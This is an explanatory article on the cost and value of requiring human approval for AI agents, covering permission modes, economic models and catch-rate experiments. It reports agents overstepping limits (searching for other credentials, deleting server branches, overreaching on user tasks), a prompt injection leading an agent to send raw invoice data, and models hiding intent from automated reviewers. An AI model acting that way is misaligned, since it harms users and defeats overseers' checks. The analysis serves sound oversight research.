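# The economic cost of requiring human approval for AI agents, and whether such limits last

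## How human approval works and where its costs come from

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can itself delete a folder or email a customer. Many companies therefore keep a human in the loop, meaning that the agent cannot complete certain actions until a person approves them. This prevents some damage but also reduces output, because approving actions takes people's time and the work stops until they respond.

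Programming shows most plainly how human approval works. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works directly in a programmer's files and command line. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes its Manual mode, in which the agent reads the project's files freely but needs permission for most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. Before each of these actions, the agent shows an approval prompt and waits for a person to allow or refuse it.

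Suppose the programmer has typed "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and a team usually keeps its branches on a shared server.) The agent lists the branches on the server and writes a command to delete those whose names match a pattern. In Manual mode the command waits for approval, so a programmer who meant only the copies on one laptop can refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from an internal incident log. The log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a server. To catch the delete command, though, the programmer also has to answer the prompts for running the tests, making a folder and downloading a library.

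### Seven arrangements, from most human involvement to least

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a developer canaçve a very capable agent consult its user before every step or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly separate what a model can do from what its owner has authorised it to do.

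The products on sale offer finer choices than those five roles. In rough order they are:

1. Approval of every action. "Every" is loose, since Claude Code's Manual mode lets file reads through. Codex, the coding agent from OpenAI, has a comparable policy under which it asks before running any command outside a trusted set.

2. Approval of a plan. The agent explores, writes out what it proposes to do, and edits nothing until the person accepts. One decision then covers many actions, though the person is judging a description of them. The accepted plan still has to run under some other arrangement, and Claude Code offers a choice at that moment between checking each edit by hand and leaving the checks to software.

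3. Approval of risky actions only. The agent works freely inside a boundary and asks when it needs to cross it. The boundary is often a sandbox, a closed-off environment that gives the agent certain folders and little or no network access. The difficulty, as Feng and colleagues note, lies in telling reliably which actions are consequential enough to need a person.

4. Narrow permissions with no prompts. Narrow permissions are limits set in advance on which files, systems, networks or tools an agent may use. In this arrangement nobody is on call: the software refuses whatever the limits do not cover, and the agent carries on without it. People do their part once, when they write the limits. Companies also combine narrow permissions with prompts. The network policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

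5. Automated approval. A second AI system, not a person, decides whether each action may go ahead. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay as they were and only the reviewer changes. In Claude Code, where this is now the starting mode for most interactive sessions, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's engineers withhold the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot argue its way to a yes. A refusal goes back to the agent, which can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts to the person resume.

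6. Review of finished work. The agent acts first and a person checks the result, for instance by reading the changed lines of code before they go into the product. This suits work that people can undo. It does nothing about an email that has already gone out.

7. Bypass mode, a setting in which the agent acts without any approval check. Claude Code's version retains a few stops, such as one before a command that would erase the user's home directory, and the user can turn that one off too. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments.

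The order is rough because effort varies within each arrangement. For example, a line-by-line review of finished code can take longer than answering a few prompts. Users can easily switch between arrangements. In Claude Code, a keystroke moves a session to the next mode, although bypass mode is available only if the user enabled it at launch, and an administrator can block it for a whole organisation.

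### The parts of the oversight cost

The oversight cost is the output lost to human approval or narrow permissions. It has several parts, and a figure for one of them is a poor guide to the total. The first two are the reviewer's time and the agent's waiting time. In a hypothetical example, an agent needs two hours of running time for a task and raises twelve approval prompts along the way. The programmer spends thirty seconds on each prompt, or six minutes in total. But the programmer is busy with other work, so each prompt takes ten minutes on average to get an answer. The agent therefore waits two hours, and the task takes four hours instead of two.

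The reviewer's time is easier to price than the waiting time, because it can be valued at the reviewer's wage. It grows with the number of prompts and the difficulty of each. A reviewer can check a command that lists a folder at a glance, but a long script needs careful reading, possibly by an expert. Waiting time is harder to price because an idle agent itself costs little, while the delay may cost the company a great deal, or nothing if nobody needs the job before Monday. Reducing one kind of time can also increase the other. A programmer who watches the screen throughout can cut the waiting to almost nothing, but spends the whole two hours doing so.

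Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that someone with a whole team of agents cannot have production halt every few minutes over a routine web request. Anthropic writes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that nobody can start a large task and walk away if every command triggers a prompt. Both companies sell agents and were introducing a product with fewer prompts when they wrote this, but their account of how prompts interrupt work is plausible.

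Approval prompts also interrupt other work. Most reviewers do something else between prompts, and they need time to get back into it after each one. Approval logs miss this time because they cover only the interval between the prompt and the click. Running several agents at once probably makes the problem worse, because their prompts arrive at unrelated moments.

Narrow permissions prevent agents from doing some tasks. An agent with no network access cannot install a missing library or look up current documentation, and if the job depends on either, it fails or is left half done. Someone can widen the limits, but that also takes labour. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Codex's default restrictions often make long background sessions impossible.

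The last part of the cost is work that people never delegate to agents. A programmer who expects twenty approval prompts may do the job by hand or drop it. An employer may keep agents away from the customer database because nobody has time to approve their actions there. This part could be larger than all the others, but usage records omit it because they cover only tasks that people handed over.

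Some pauses are not part of the oversight cost. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. An agent that stops because an instruction was ambiguous needs the answer to do the job properly, so the delay would exist even without oversight. Automated approval uses computing power, adds a short delay before each action it reviews, and sometimes blocks a harmless one. Those losses also fall outside the oversight cost as defined above, but any comparison of human and automated reviewers has to include them.

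### Gross cost and net cost

These are all gross costs. The net cost equals the gross cost minus the harm that approval prevents, and it can be negative, since refusing one command may save a team a week of reconstruction. How much harm approval prevents depends on how often agents attempt something harmful, how much damage the attempt would do, and the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a human or automated reviewer stops.

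Anthropic's engineers give four reasons why an agent might attempt such an action. It may be overeager and go further towards the user's goal than the user would allow, as when an agent met a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though the engineers wrote that they did not currently see this in practice. Overeager actions are hard for a reviewer to recognise because they look like reasonable problem-solving, and only someone who knows what the user authorised can tell that they went too far.

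The catch rate also depends on the number of prompts. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval prompts accumulate, so more prompts can both raise the gross cost and lower the benefit. Users can also avoid prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe some who write a standing rule allowing any command that begins with "python", which lets through almost any program, and others who give up and switch to full access, Codex's bypass mode. Both choices reduce the oversight cost and the protection.

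The net value of human approval also depends on the alternative. Its benefit over bypass mode includes every harmful action it stops, but its benefit over automated approval includes only the additional harm it stops, while the costs of waiting and interruption stay nearly the same. The net value also depends on whose losses are counted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. A company that counts only its own losses can therefore find approval too expensive even when society as a whole would gain from it.

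### A safety measure that waits for a shock

Limits on autonomy are unusual among AI safety proposals because they are available now. A setting can make an agent ask for approval before each command, whereas giving a model reliably good goals, or reading its intentions from its internal workings, requires scientific advances that nobody can schedule. Approval can work even when nobody understands the model's motives, but only if the reviewer can recognise a harmful action, which is a demanding condition. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their automated reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could submit a request that looks benign, or act inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. A person reviewing requests at the same boundary would have much the same weaknesses.

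Governments already recommend such limits. Singapore's framework, announced by its digital ministry (MDDI) in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises organisations to restrict agents' autonomy and access, and to define checkpoints that require human approval. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on adopting agents carefully. Because this is only advice, competitors can ignore it and keep the output that an organisation gives up by following it.

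Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, in money, time or performance, of making an AI system behave as intended, compared with building one without that assurance. The oversight cost is similar, and customers bear it in every task. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax unless someone enforces universal standards. He argued that even a ten per cent loss of performance might be prohibitive, because customers of AI models can switch suppliers so cheaply. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between finding the will to pay the tax and reducing it. Automated approval is an attempt to reduce it. An autonomy mandate is a binding rule from a government or an employer that limits what agents may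 do without a person. It makes everyone under the rule pay the tax.

If competition discourages companies from paying for human approval on their own, and governments hesitate to require it, approval may have to wait for an incident bad enough to change what customers or governments demand. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* explains that strong policy change comes most readily when people feel a problem acutely enough to accept the perceived cost of the solution. The incident doesn't change the gross cost of approval, but it raises people's estimate of the harm that approval prevents.

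Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) adds that the measure should be ready beforehand, since crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which governments could conclude relatively quickly because a full draft had existed for years. Human approval is more ready than most safety measures because the software already has a setting for it.

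Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that a policy platform that depends on shocks is a substantial risk, because the public may never connect the harm with AI, or may do so only after a delayed investigation, when the political opportunity has passed. His examples are engineered pandemics and cybercrime, where AI's role is hard to see. His argument is probably weaker for an agent that wipes a company's database in front of its owners, but such an accident may also be too small to make a legislature act.

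A mandate adopted after a shock may not last, because the oversight cost recurs every working day while memory of the incident fades. Erosion is the weakening of a mandate by repeal, exemption, delay, non-enforcement or routine approval without reading. Repeal and most exemptions require a public decision, but routine approval without reading can develop without one. The organisation still complies on paper while the catch rate gradually falls.

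## What economic models say about the loss

The size of the oversight cost depends mostly on how long a person's review takes compared with the agent's own work. Suppose a task takes a person 300 minutes. An agent does it in 10 minutes, and a reviewer then needs 30 minutes to check the result before anyone may use it. Agent and reviewer together take 40 minutes, so the work goes 7.5 times as fast as it did by hand. Without the review it would go 30 times as fast. The general formula is:

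speed-up = human time / (agent time + review time)

If a better model cuts the agent's time to 1 minute, the speed-up rises to 300 times without review but only 9.7 times with review.

| Agent time | Speed-up with a 30-minute review | Speed-up without review | Share of potential output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 7.5 | 30 | 75% |
| 1 minute | 9.7 | 300 | 97% |
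| 6 seconds | just under 10 | 3,000 | 99.7% |

The share lost is the review time divided by the total time. This share grows as the rest of the work gets faster, even though the review time stays the same and output under review keeps rising. If a five-hour job needs 30 minutes of review, it can never be done more than 10 times faster, whereas the same job without review has no such cap.

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which writing the design takes 20 per cent of a project's time. An AI that writes 20 times as fast makes the project only 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one would make it 1.25 times as fast. The paper uses this arithmetic to warn against extrapolating carelessly from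 one stage, but adds that large gains are still possible because agents may speed up the checking too.

If review time also fell tenfold, to 3 minutes, the speed-up would be 75 and the share lost would stay at 75 per cent. The loss therefore grows only if agents speed up more quickly than reviewers do. That seems likely for work that a person has to read and understand, and less likely where a test can show whether the work is correct. The formula also treats every unreviewed result as usable, which overstates the gain from skipping review. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls checking a "verification tax" and counts net productivity as the time saved on a draft minus the time spent checking it. In Frey's view, an unchecked draft is not a finished product when someone has to answer for the outcome.

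### Parallel agents and the queue for a reviewer

If a reviewer reads one result while the agent produces the next, the reviewer can check 16 results in an eight-hour day, compared with 12 if they take turns. A person working by hand completes 1.6 tasks a day, so 16 is the full tenfold speed-up. One agent is enough to reach it because the agent finishes three tasks during each review. Ten agents could produce 480 results a day without review, but the reviewer could still check only 16.

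*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) finds the same limit, but in its model the fixed part of the job is the share new enough to need human thought. If that share is a tenth, no number of agents can make the job more than ten times as fast. The paper also gives the standard reply, based on Gustafson's law, that a company can use extra agents to do more routine work in the same time instead of doing one job faster. Under an approval rule, that means assigning agents more of the work that needs little review.

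*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper by the builders of a chip-designing agent, reports that human review is their major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for the human designers to think through the main constraints before the agent starts.

Even 16 results a day is too optimistic, because results don't arrive exactly when the reviewer is free. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose scarce resource is reviewers' attention. They use a classic formula from queueing theory, in which the average wait is the product of three things:

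average wait = (busy share / (1 − busy share)) × variability factor × average time per task

The busy share is the fraction of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. The variability factor is one half if every review takes equally long, and 1 if the spread of review times equals their average. With a factor of 1 and 30-minute reviews, a result waits half an hour on average when the reviewer is busy half the time. The wait rises to two hours at 80 per cent and four and a half hours at 90 per cent, and at 100 per cent the queue grows without limit. A company that wants an average wait of half an hour can therefore send this reviewer only eight results a day. That cuts the speed-up from 10 to 5, though the reviewer can do other work between reviews.

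Bartolucci and Vivo also let reviewers make mistakes. In their model, longer checking catches more errors, but each extra minute helps less than the one before, and some errors may escape however long the review lasts. Missed errors come back to the same team as repair work, so AI can lengthen waits even when it shortens the average task. Suppose a job takes exactly 60 minutes by hand. With AI it takes 20 minutes of review, plus a 10 per cent chance of a 300-minute repair, or 50 minutes on average. If a job arrives every 100 minutes on average, the formula gives a wait of 45 minutes for the manual team and 106 minutes for the team with AI, because the rare long repairs hold up every job behind them. If jobs arrive every 62 minutes on average, the manual team is nearly overloaded and its wait rises to 15 hours, compared with a little over 7 hours for the team with AI.

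Their most useful result for approval is that the best policy catches fewer errors when the queue is long. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the team does best to check fewer drafts and to check them less thoroughly. Even perfectly alert reviewers with no approval fatigue would do the same, which suggests that training and reminders can't fully protect the catch rate if reviewers have too much to review.

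Accuracy alone is also not enough for a company to estimate how much human review an agent will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to bring both to 76 per cent reliability. At 30 minutes a review, that would be 19.6 hours per hundred tasks for the first system and 14.8 for the second.

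### When approval pays

For a single action, the net value of approval comes down to one comparison. Approval pays when:

probability of harm × catch rate × loss > review cost + delay cost

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and the reviewer would catch half of the harmful cases. Approval then prevents $2.50 of expected loss. Fifteen seconds of review at $100 an hour costs $0.42. If nothing else is waiting, approval is worth about six times what it costs.

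Approval loses money if the delay costs more than $2.08 per action, the difference between the two figures. If a request waits ten minutes for an answer, the break-even cost of delay is $12.50 an hour. A delayed overnight job probably costs less than that, and a software release that keeps three engineers waiting costs far more.

The 50 per cent catch rate is an illustration; controlled experiments have measured actual rates. If delay cost nothing, approval in this example would be worthwhile at any catch rate above about 8 per cent or, with the catch rate kept at 50 per cent, for any harm more likely than 1 in 60,000. So a mediocre reviewer can be worth having if they answer quickly. The rule omits the cost of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake, which should be added to the right-hand side.

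When applied to each action separately, the rule favours requiring approval only for risky ones. Listing the files in a folder almost never does damage, so even a 15-second review isn't worthwhile, while a command that deletes a database may justify an hour of review. The rule also implies that safer agents need less approval. If the probability of harm falls to 1 in 100,000, the benefit drops to $0.25, which is less than the same prompt costs. But companies tend to give better agents more important work, which raises the possible loss.

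The value of approval is hard to estimate when losses are very rare and very large. With the same catch rate, a 1 in 10 million chance of a $1 billion loss would justify spending $50 on every action, while a 1 in 10 billion chance would justify only five cents. A company can't tell from its own records which chance is correct, because a log of a few hundred thousand actions would almost certainly contain no such loss in either case.

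Several 2026 papers set out related rules for when to review agents' actions. The simplest rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is to review every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. The answer changes when errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. Suppose a review costs 42 cents and an unreviewed action does 25 cents of expected harm when nearly everything else is reviewed. Under the simple rule, the company should review nothing. But if the harm per action would rise to 62.5 cents with no review at all, then under the paper's formula the company should leave only about 23 per cent of actions unreviewed. This is a strong argument for keeping some approval even when single actions look too safe to be worth reviewing. However, the paper presents the formula as a conceptual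 model, not an estimate, and nobody knows how strongly agents' errors spread in practice.

That formula also assumes a catch rate of 100 per cent, so that no reviewed action does harm. So does the cost formula in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), which assigns a higher cost to each decision passed to a person and penalises errors only in decisions the agent makes alone. Both therefore overstate what a tired or hurried reviewer can achieve. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) instead treats oversight as lowering the probability that a failure leads to harm, though not necessarily to zero. The total cost is lowest at the level of automation where a little more would save as much in running and oversight costs as it would add in expected losses. To find that level, a company would need to estimate these costs and losses for its own business.

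### Two economies, with and without autonomous AI

Requiring human approval affects a whole economy differently from a single company, because wages and jobs adjust. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares two economies with the same people, computers and equally knowledgeable AI, which differ only in whether the AI may work alone.

In the model, each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. Solving a problem produces one unit of output, and failing produces nothing. Firms have at most two layers: workers, who take on problems, and solvers, who help with the ones workers can't solve. Each request for help uses some of the solver's time. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do anything a person with that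 knowledge can do, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice. Computing power is plentiful, so people's time is the scarce resource.

Total output is higher when AI can work autonomously than when it can only advise people. In the restricted economy, some computers stand idle because there are too few people to advise. If agents can solve 85 per cent of problems, each extra unit of computing power adds 0.85 units of output in the autonomous economy and none in the restricted one. The loss therefore grows with the number of computers.

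The restriction helps some people. Suppose the agents are the same as before and each request for help takes half a unit of the solver's time. By Ide and Talamàs's wage formulas, someone who can solve no problems alone earns 0.85 if AI may only advise, because otherwise idle computers make advice free. If AI may work alone, the same person earns 0.425, because the firm has to pay what the AI could have produced by itself instead of advising. The most knowledgeable people generally do better with autonomous AI, which takes over their routine work and brings them only the hard problems. Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulators face a trade-off between output and equality, but leave its size to future research.

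In the model, a "non-autonomous" AI only gives advice, so their result doesn't measure the cost of approval prompts. A coding agent that waits for permission before each command still does most of the production itself, so it lies somewhere between the two economies, as the authors say most applications do. The model also has no harmful actions, and the worst that an agent or a person can do is fail to solve a problem. With no accidents to prevent, a limit on autonomy can't raise total output, so the direction of the result follows from the assumptions. The model's contributions are the effect on wages and the finding that the loss grows with computing power.

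### Human checking as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption about unchecked work. In its model, an agent's work counts as productive only if a person can afford to verify it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks.)

They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify it equals the expert's wage, multiplied by the time before anyone can tell whether the result was good, and divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a bad investment. Firms use an agent when automation costs less than a worker, and they verify the result only when verification costs less than the most they are willing to pay for safety. As computers improve, more tasks become cheap to automate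 but remain too expensive to verify. The authors call these tasks the "runaway risk zone".

The shortage can also get worse by itself. Experts learn to judge work by doing it, and agents take over the junior jobs where future experts would have learned. In the simplified version of the model, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves their stock of experience, which doubles the cost of verification. Automated approval looks like a cheap alternative for firms, but an agent and an AI reviewer with similar training may miss the same errors. The model represents this with a penalty that makes AI drift away from human intentions faster. The authors assume that the penalty is large but do not measure it.

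In Catalini and colleagues' model, less experience makes verification more expensive, but any verification a firm pays for works. The model therefore leaves out reviewers who approve requests without checking them properly. It also assumes that unchecked work adds nothing to productive capacity, even when the agent's goals match people's perfectly. In reality, a well-behaved agent produces plenty of useful work that nobody checks. Ide and Talamàs count all successful unchecked work as output, so the real loss from requiring approval probably lies between what the two models imply.

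### Weak links

If human approval remained compulsory everywhere, its effect on growth would depend on how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that it does so poorly. They treat tasks as "weak links", all of them essential, so total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even with an infinite supply of every other.

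The speed-up formula is a small example of the same mathematics. An agent that takes 10 minutes per task can do six tasks an hour, and a reviewer who takes 30 minutes per task can check two. Taking turns, they would finish one and a half tasks an hour. An infinitely fast agent would raise that to two. Economists would call this a production function with an elasticity of substitution of one half. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and Jones and Tonetti's results require only that it be well below one.

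They apply the idea to American history. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people went on improving at their actual rates, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. In their account, most of the growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Very little came from machines getting better at tasks they already did.

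This is one of the few figures for what a fixed boundary between human and machine work could cost, but it isn't an estimate of the cost of requiring human approval. The hypothetical freeze stops all new automation for 73 years, whereas an approval rule lets machines do the work and reserves only the decision for people. The figure is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they describe as "heroic".

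Their projections for AI show how much the last few human tasks matter. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak link. A permanent rule that a person must approve every important action would keep one weak link in place, which in this model rules out explosive growth. Other economists are less sure that bottlenecks restrict growth this much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough. An approval rule would stop that spread at the reviewing stage, so it is unclear how far this result would apply.

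In Jones and Tonetti's model, people are slow, but there are no accidents or careless reviewers. In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links may delay the gains from AI while making the risks arrive sooner. If everything depends on every link, damage to one can cause very large losses. Jones gives the example of someone using a powerful AI to hack the financial system. An agent that disabled a payment network by accident could do similar damage.

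### When others bear the loss

Most of the cost of a broken payment network would fall on people who had no say in how the agent was set up. For a company that counts only its own losses, the break-even rule becomes:

probability of harm × catch rate × loss × company's share of the loss > review cost + delay cost

In the earlier example, approval prevented $2.50 of expected loss and cost $0.42. If the company bears only 10 per cent of the loss, approval is worth $0.25 to it, so it will skip a review that would leave society $2.08 better off. With no delay, the company chooses approval only if it bears at least a sixth of the loss. If delay costs $1 per action, that threshold rises to 57 per cent. Society still gains from approval in that case, so delay widens the range of situations in which the company skips a review that would benefit society.

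Catalini and colleagues build this into their model. Firms compare the cost of verification with their private cost of failure and leave the remaining risk to the rest of the economy, which makes it "privately rational" to use agents that nobody has checked. Their remedy is to make the company legally liable for the harm its agents do, or to make it buy insurance whose price reflects that harm, so that it spends more on checking their work. With full liability, the company's share is 100 per cent and the two rules become the same. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the agent and the company can afford to pay. A small firm whose agent causes a $1 billion loss will go bankrupt long before it has paid, so it has little reason to consider the part it could never cover.

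The models by Ide and Talamàs and by Jones and Tonetti have no such gap, because in them nobody's agent harms anyone else. This is why Ide and Talamàs can prove that the market outcome in their model is efficient. Both models therefore measure what society loses by limiting autonomy, but not what it gains.

An organization may also require too much approval, because part of the harm from a delay can fall on customers, patients or other companies. For example, a hospital that fears a lawsuit more than it minds a longer waiting list may make its agent wait for a signature before booking a scan, even if the delay is worse for its patients.

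## What controlled experiments show about the cost and value of approval

The value of approval depends on the catch rate, which was far below 50 per cent for people in a large experiment with a coding agent. Anthropic ran the experiment before it made automated approval the default, and describes it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in the study's test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

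The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

The automated reviewer caught nearly everything that the testers caught, and it also blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the automated reviewer would have let through, about one in twenty of those it missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent.

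### How the set-up affects the two rates

The test environment probably lowered the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent. The code wasn't theirs, so a deletion would not have harmed them, and they had little reason to know which folders or servers mattered. A programmer looking after an employer's database knows more and has more to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Anyone who read a clearly dangerous command should have recognised it, so the rate may mostly reflect how many people were still reading.

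The choice of commands probably helped the automated reviewer too. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these. The reviewer also has access to the user's request, and a planted command is unrelated to it, whereas an overeager agent's actions arise from the task. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either reviewer refused.

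The decline over a session is the best experimental evidence of approval fatigue among people supervising agents, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, they made up a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth, and this explains part of the decline. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the decline was more than two-thirds.

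Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, so independent replication would be valuable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But Willison points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and asks for independent confirmation of the company's separate results on prompt injection.

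Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded them and found that 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with automated approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The gap was much smaller than in the experiment, where people missed nearly eight times as many commands as automated approval did. However, users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

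### What the catch rates are worth

In the earlier break-even example, each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $5. The measured catch rates give these values:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harm prevented per action |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | $0.85 |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | $0.68 |
| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.25 |
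| Automated reviewer | 89% | $4.45 |

Fifteen seconds of a person's time costs $0.42. Compared with bypass mode, the average tester's approval is worth 26 cents more than it costs if waiting for it delays no work. If each request waits ten minutes for an answer, approval costs more than it is worth once delay costs more than $1.56 an hour. After 50 prompts, approval costs 17 cents more per action than it is worth, even with no delay.

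A person who checks every action after the automated reviewer adds less than 3 cents. At the same probability of harm, the possible loss would have to exceed $700,000 before that second check paid for itself. This threshold is rough because it rests on the six commands that only people caught, but it fits the company's advice to still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure personally.

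### Prompts with more information

Even a reviewer who reads every prompt can miss harm that the prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is permitted and the file name is ordinary.

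In one experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them harmful, on one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, people caught 45 per cent of the harmful requests and took a median of 16 seconds. When the screen added the exact details of the action, they caught 57 per cent. With a third screen, which also showed the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they caught 68 per cent but took 39 seconds. The fourth screen presented the same facts with a short statement of what the action would do, and people caught 76 per cent in 33 seconds.

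The benefit of that last change is uncertain, since the estimated difference in approvals of harmful requests ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The screen also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they had the log or the statement.

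More information also made people refuse more harmless requests: 8 per cent with the conventional prompt and 14 per cent with the best screen. If each mistaken refusal wastes five minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour, the running example becomes:

| Per action | Conventional prompt | Best screen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $2.25 | $3.79 |
| Review time | $0.45 | $0.92 |
| Harmless actions refused | $0.69 | $1.18 |
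| Net value, with no delay | about $1.10 | about $1.70 |

The better screen is worth using even though it doubles the review time. In both cases the mistaken refusals cost more than the reviewing. Reviewers would probably make fewer of these mistakes in ordinary work, because people who rarely see a harmful request have less reason to be suspicious. For the same reason, they would probably catch a smaller share of the harmful requests.

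Uninformative approval prompts also contribute to harm outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that uninformative approval contributed to 31 of them. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains.

### Ordinary users

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

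People who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the overreach and spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. In a second group, an AI model approved 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the person. Those 10 included all seven cases of overreach, but people approved 46 per cent of the overreach. If a model can only refer risky actions to a person, not block them itself, that person's judgement still limits how much overreach is blocked.

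A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only 40 per cent of the overreach. Most had chosen "ask" and then approved the agent's requests.

Some of this overreach did little harm. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have wanted. Excluding that action, the group's blocking rate rises to 68 per cent.

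### Checking finished work

People can also check the result after the agent has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

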